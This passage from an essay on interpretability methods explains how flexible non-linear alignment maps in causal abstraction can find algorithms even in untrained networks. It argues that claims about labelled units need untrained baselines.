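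More elaborate interventions can have the opposite problem and find mechanisms that don't exist. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined *causal abstraction*, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the first or second person named is the giver. If researchers replace its value with one from a sentence where the first person gives, the algorithm's answer changes to "Kristi".

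To test the network, researchers look for the same variable in its activations. They train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites an activation vector in new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable. They swap those coordinates between two sentences, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

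The result depends on how flexible the map is. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activation space but not bend it. When Sutter and colleagues allowed non-linear maps, they reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models, which can't do the task. They also found good matches in the two smallest models after training, though neither had learned the task. On a simpler task with two possible answers, a flexible map reached over 80% accuracy with a random network.

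They also proved that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm fits any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activation vectors, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network already performs the task correctly.

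The theorem relies on each input producing different activations. An unlimited map can use these to identify the input and choose, for every swap, activations that lead to the required answer. The theorem's last condition excludes random networks, so it doesn't explain the experiments on them. Those experiments separately show that a map can learn to produce the right answers even when the network can't.

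The maps worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that had not appeared in the maps' training data. A map that had found a real variable for word order should not depend on the names, so testing on new names is a good way to detect a map that has only fitted its examples.

Linear maps also gave more believable results. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a flexible map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, while a linear map's score roughly followed the model's own and came close to perfect only at the end. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only where there is reason to think the network stores the feature linearly, and offer no general rule for how much flexibility to allow. Researchers faced the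 same problem with large probes that could memorise a task.

Interventions that rely on a trained map need an untrained baseline as much as labels do. Setting a unit to zero is less likely to give a spurious result, because it doesn't require fitting a map. It can still change an untrained network's output, since even random output weights pass on a unit's activity. To show that a network uses a unit for a task, zeroing the unit has to worsen the network's performance on a task it could already do.

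### Exploratory work

Not every label is meant as evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses instead of testing them, and studies of how well people understand an explanation. A researcher who labels a unit "legal terms" may only want an idea for the next experiment, such as switching the unit off while the model drafts a contract. The experiment provides the evidence, so it doesn't matter that labelling an untrained network's units would have led to similar ideas.

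Compute is another reason for the exemption, though the amount needed varies with the method. As the paper points out, some null models need little. Rotating the activations or shuffling the labels takes at most one run through the network and no retraining. Sparse autoencoders need more, because a separate one has to be trained for each untrained network. Requiring several before anyone may look at a new model's latents would discourage exploration.

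However, a good score doesn't help much in choosing which units to explore. If 70% of untrained units pass the labelling test and training shaped half of the units in the trained network, a researcher who follows up 100 passing units can expect training to have shaped at most 59 of them. Picking 100 units at random would give about 50. The label's wording may still help the researcher decide what to test.

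The exemption for exploratory work also ends when a researcher presents the labels as a result. If a researcher reports that 78% of a model's units have good labels and concludes that the method has uncovered what the model learned, readers need to know how many units would also have good labels in an untrained network.
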